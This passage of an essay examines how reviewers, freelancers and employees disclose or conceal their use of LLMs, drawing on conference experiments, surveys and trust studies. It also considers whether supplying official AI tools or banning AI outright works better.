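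The disclosure rule seems to have done little. The organizers didn't want to penalize reviewers who had used an LLM for writing if their judgements were reasonable, so they enforced the policy mostly by flagging fully generated reviews. That was humane, but a reviewer who polished a review with an LLM without disclosing it had little to fear, even though the rule made non-disclosure an ethics violation.

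### Why people keep quiet

Freelancers face a similar choice about whether to tell clients they use AI. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers, surveyed 100 more, and asked 145 clients similar questions. Of the 41 interviewees, 16 disclosed AI use only if the client asked, five volunteered it and three wouldn't disclose it. The others decided case by case or mentioned AI while stressing that they had kept control of the work.

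In the surveys, 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to volunteer their AI use, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. Much of the silence came from a mistaken belief that clients already knew. Nearly two thirds of freelancers thought clients could spot AI use most of the time, while clients rated their own ability to do so at 3.1 out of 5. One freelancer took a client's lack of comment as "a silent 'yes'". Most of the interviewees kept quiet because they thought announcing AI use would be awkward, like telling a boss which program they use for email, rather than out of fear.

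Others knew a client could end the contract or demand a refund, but thought few clients minded enough to do either. One said "it's better to ask for forgiveness than permission" because the benefits of AI outweighed the drawbacks.

Hwang and colleagues then showed 100 new freelancers some of the clients' written AI policies. Where a policy banned AI, clients expected anyone who broke the rule to tell them, but freelancers often saw the ban as a reason to stay silent, since disclosure would confirm their misconduct. Where a policy allowed some AI use, about half of the freelancers thought they had to disclose it without being asked, though most clients said this was unnecessary. Clients would therefore be more likely to hear about AI use that worried them less. Authors' disclosures at the two conferences Mohapatra and Pruthi studied were also skewed towards uses that people considered harmless.

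Freelancers' behavior is only a rough guide to reviewers' behavior. More than 80% of the clients encouraged some AI use, and a freelancer's income depends on satisfying them. A referee under CVPR's ban has a much stronger reason not to disclose AI use, and probably more reason to avoid it.

#### The cost of admitting it

People who admit to using AI are trusted less. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) compared trust in people who disclosed AI use with trust in people who didn't. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants (Schilke and Reimann, *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, 2025), and made this comparison in each case. The tasks ranged from communication to art, and the people who disclosed included professors, supervisors and subordinates.

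Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust in firms fell by 18% when they disclosed using AI in their advertisements, and trust in graphic designers who disclosed AI use fell by 20%. Disclosure also lowered trust among participants who often used AI themselves.

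Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. This penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use, so staying silent is risky. Schilke and Reimann say in an article for the University of Arizona that the penalty may or may not fade as AI becomes more common.

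Leaving conscience aside, disclosure is the cheaper choice only if

cost of disclosing < chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

The table applies this to a gatekeeper who has already used an LLM. The 16 comes from the grading experiment, and the 18% is the rough estimate of the share of LLM users that ICML's markers caught. The other numbers are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Cost of exposure | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
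|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use, disclosed to the person judged | 16 | 32 | 5% | 1.6 | Silence |
| The same, with better detection and a heavy penalty for hiding it | 16 | 100 | 18% | 18 | Disclosure |
| Permitted use, disclosed only to the organizers, who don't hold it against anyone | 1 | 32 | 5% | 1.6 | Disclosure |
| Banned use, with the same penalty for confessing as for getting caught | 100 | 100 | 18% | 18 | Silence |

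In the first row, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 50% before disclosure became the less harmful choice for the user. With an 18% chance, exposure would have to do the user at least 5.6 times as much harm as disclosure. Under a ban with no leniency for confession, staying silent carries less expected harm unless exposure is certain. The ban may still persuade people not to use an LLM at all, which the table leaves out. Some people also disclose because they think it is right, whatever the consequences for them.

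Institutions can make it less risky to disclose AI use by changing who sees the disclosure. Authors don't know who wrote an anonymous review, so any loss of trust affects the review more than the reviewer, whereas students know which professor used AI. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) says that authors can see the reviewer's answer to a question about AI use. Showing authors the answer is fairer to them than keeping it confidential, but they may use it to dismiss a sound criticism.

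The amount of detail in a disclosure may also affect trust. In a study of news readers, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that detailed disclosures of AI use reduced trust, while one-line disclosures didn't. Yet about two thirds of the participants said they preferred detailed disclosures. Hwang and colleagues propose a "disclosure ladder", on which minor uses need no disclosure, supportive ones need a brief note and substantial ones need an account of the process. This would spare reviewers from reporting punctuation fixes. But the people who relied most on AI would have to give the most detail, and they probably have the most trust to lose.

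Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which reviewers describe how they used an LLM, with examples such as asking it to help verify a theorem. If the form lists ordinary uses and every reviewer has to fill it in, reporting one of those uses should feel less like admitting wrongdoing. The form won't help with forbidden uses unless the conference also promises not to punish reviewers for what they report.

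### Supplying the tool

A conference that supplies an LLM can read its logs, so it doesn't need to rely on disclosure for use of that tool. The most ambitious test of this approach is the NeurIPS 2026 experiment, in which reviewers review some papers unaided and others with an official LLM, under minimal or structured guidance. NeurIPS planned to assign papers to conditions at random and to include only papers whose authors consented. Area chairs would rate the reviews without knowing which condition they came from.

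NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published results as of early December 2026. The results should show more about how reviewers work with an LLM than the ICML experiment could, because ICML never saw its reviewers' prompts. The blind ratings will also be useful, though area chairs may again favour longer reviews.

Private chatbot use could shrink the measured effect, as it may have at ICML. Suppose 70% of NeurIPS reviewers use an LLM when the conference offers one and, as in ICML's survey, 22.5% use one when it's forbidden. If private and official help affect reviews equally, the experiment would measure less than half of the true effect (0.70 − 0.225 = 0.475). Nobody knows how many NeurIPS reviewers use an LLM when it's forbidden, and neither the official logs nor the hidden markers can show it.

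ACL Rolling Review offers its reviewers a narrower tool, REVAS, which reads the weaknesses section of a draft review and flags comments that are vague, hard to verify or based on poor reasons, such as the complaint that a method is too simple. It doesn't write any of the review or see the paper, and its operators run it on their own computers. In the March 2026 round, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. The revised drafts scored better on REVAS's own measures, but this is a weak test because following a tool's advice should improve scores on that tool. ACL Rolling Review says a wider evaluation is needed.

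#### Why private use continues

A supplied tool doesn't replace everything a private chatbot can do. REVAS doesn't explain difficult proofs, find related work or write summaries, so a reviewer who wants help with any of these still has a reason to open ChatGPT. A conference that builds a tool to do all of them has to decide whether to allow requests it considers improper, and reviewers can take any requests it blocks to a private chatbot.

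Logging also discourages the reviewers whom the organizers most want to observe. Someone who wants a chatbot to invent weaknesses in a paper is unlikely to ask for them on the conference's website, even under a random code. Other reviewers may prefer the model they already pay for and know how to use. At NeurIPS, reviewers had access to the official LLM for only some of their papers, so those who came to depend on it might have been tempted to use a private one for the rest.

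Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers supplied with an official LLM tool might still use others. They favour supplying one anyway because it could give everyone equal access, protect manuscripts better and provide data on how reviewers use it.

### What ICML's participants wanted

In their survey, Kim and colleagues asked reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs which LLM uses future conferences should allow, assuming everyone obeyed the rules. Most supported using LLMs to polish text, understand papers and find related work. Far fewer supported letting an LLM draft a review or assess a paper's strengths, weaknesses, originality or significance.

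Very few wanted an absolute ban. Even among reviewers who hadn't used an LLM, at least 93% would allow it for something. They could therefore have personal objections to AI reviewing and still accept a colleague's use of it for grammar. (The survey excluded reviewers whom the organizers had caught, so it probably understates support for looser rules.)

Many of them worried more about enforcement than about the wording of the rules. They doubted that a conference could stop reviewers from uploading papers or tell polished reviews from generated ones. A common suggestion was that the conference host a vetted LLM that logs what reviewers do. Others wanted worked examples of acceptable use, approved prompts, and penalties for poor reviews regardless of how the reviewer had produced them.

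When the researchers asked how to improve reviews while keeping reviewers in charge of them, participants most often asked conferences to assign each reviewer fewer papers. They also wanted papers closer to their expertise and better rewards for good reviewing. Lighter loads would probably reduce some LLM use, since workload was a common excuse for improper use, but lightening them requires more reviewers or fewer submissions. ACL Rolling Review (2026) said it faced a "reviewing crisis" and adopted a new policy for submissions from October. Of its roughly 17,000 submissions in May, 38% came from authors with no available publication record, so it can't assume that each new paper has an author qualified to review.

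Of 1,457 respondents, 786 (53.9%) favoured a pilot of fully automated reviews, clearly labelled and shown alongside human ones. Most of these supporters wanted an optional service for authors (31.7% of all respondents), while the rest wanted automated reviews for every paper, as at AAAI-26 (22.2%). Another 29.9% opposed any such reviews, and 16.1% weren't sure.

### Ban everything, or judge the review

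Some participants in a study by Kim and colleagues agreed that conferences can't enforce detailed rules but drew opposite conclusions from this. The researchers asked whether people would prefer a different policy if reviewers didn't fully comply. Of the 723 who wrote an answer, only 29 clearly said yes, and they disagreed about which policy they would prefer instead.

Some wanted a total ban, arguing that any permitted use would gradually expand until reviewers who started with polishing let the LLM write the review. A ban at least gives reviewers a rule they can't misunderstand, even if some break it. Others wanted to permit LLMs broadly and hold reviewers accountable for the quality of their reviews, because unenforceable limits mostly burden honest people.

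ICML's data give some support to the slippery-slope argument for a ban, which is that allowing some LLM use leads reviewers into forbidden uses. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of reviewers admitted an explicitly forbidden use. Under the ban, only 22.5% admitted using an LLM for anything, so the share who admitted those same uses was at least 14 percentage points lower. But the two groups also differed in how much they wanted to use LLMs and how much reason they had to deny it, which could account for the gap.

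Judging the review itself works only if area chairs can recognize a bad one, which is often hard when the review is fluent. ICLR came closest to this approach in 2026 but hasn't published numbers that would show whether it worked.

Lu and colleagues conclude that referees can give technical checks to an LLM but should judge a paper's contribution themselves. They had GPT-4o referee finance papers from 2024 conferences and checked which ones the top three finance journals published within two years. Papers that the model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published in those journals, an increase of 2.9 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5%. The model's scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance didn't. GPT-5 showed the same split between correctness and importance.

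The evidence for that division is weaker than it sounds. The main analysis covers 276 papers, and 6.5% of those is only about 18 publications, so it could easily have missed a modest ability to judge significance. Both models are also old. Still, participants at AAAI-26 made a similar complaint about AI reviews, and most people in ICML's survey would divide the work in roughly the same way. The division would make a sensible guideline, and a conference could build it into an official tool. As a rule for private chatbots, it has the usual weakness, because a reviewer who has uploaded a paper to check a proof can use the next message to ask whether the paper is important.

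Kim and colleagues think conferences may do better with clear guidance, good incentives and a culture in which reviewers can be open about LLM use than with strict rules they can't enforce. That seems right for fine distinctions, such as explaining a section versus summarizing it. It is less convincing against a simple ban for authors who want one, since ICML's ban reduced LLM use among flexible reviewers even though most violations went undetected.

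### Employers' policies

Employers have more power over their staff than conferences have over volunteers, but their AI rules are often no clearer. The clients in Hwang and colleagues' study wrote policies much like those of small employers. Some banned AI and then allowed it for drafting or administration. Others told people to use "common sense", or to avoid AI for "final decisions" without saying what counted as one. A recruiter could have a chatbot cut 200 applicants to five, choose one of them unaided, and still obey the last rule. Several wanted workers to report AI use to a manager but didn't say how much use was worth reporting.

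Freelancers also tended to misread these policies, thinking that restrictive ones allowed more AI use than the client intended and that generous ones allowed less. Those who had previously worked under an explicit AI policy interpreted new ones more accurately.

The freelancers' plans for using AI closely matched what they thought each policy allowed. Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that workers would follow clear rules. That may be too optimistic, because the freelancers were describing what they would do under an imaginary client's policy. ICML's reviewers had agreed to a clear rule, and more than a fifth of those surveyed broke it.

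Staff at a science organization preferred a commercial AI tool to the approved internal ones and had inconsistent ideas of what the policy required, according to a study by Wagman, Dearing and Chetty (2025) cited by Kim and colleagues. Neither this study nor the Melbourne survey's comparison of workplaces shows whether introducing a rule or a tool reduces private use.

No study appears to have measured recruiters' or graders' private AI use before and after their employer adopted a disclosure rule or supplied an approved chatbot. A large employer could run one fairly cheaply by introducing the rule in some randomly chosen departments six months before the others and surveying all departments anonymously during those six months. The survey would need to use something like the die-roll method, because staff who have just been told to disclose their AI use have a new reason to deny it.
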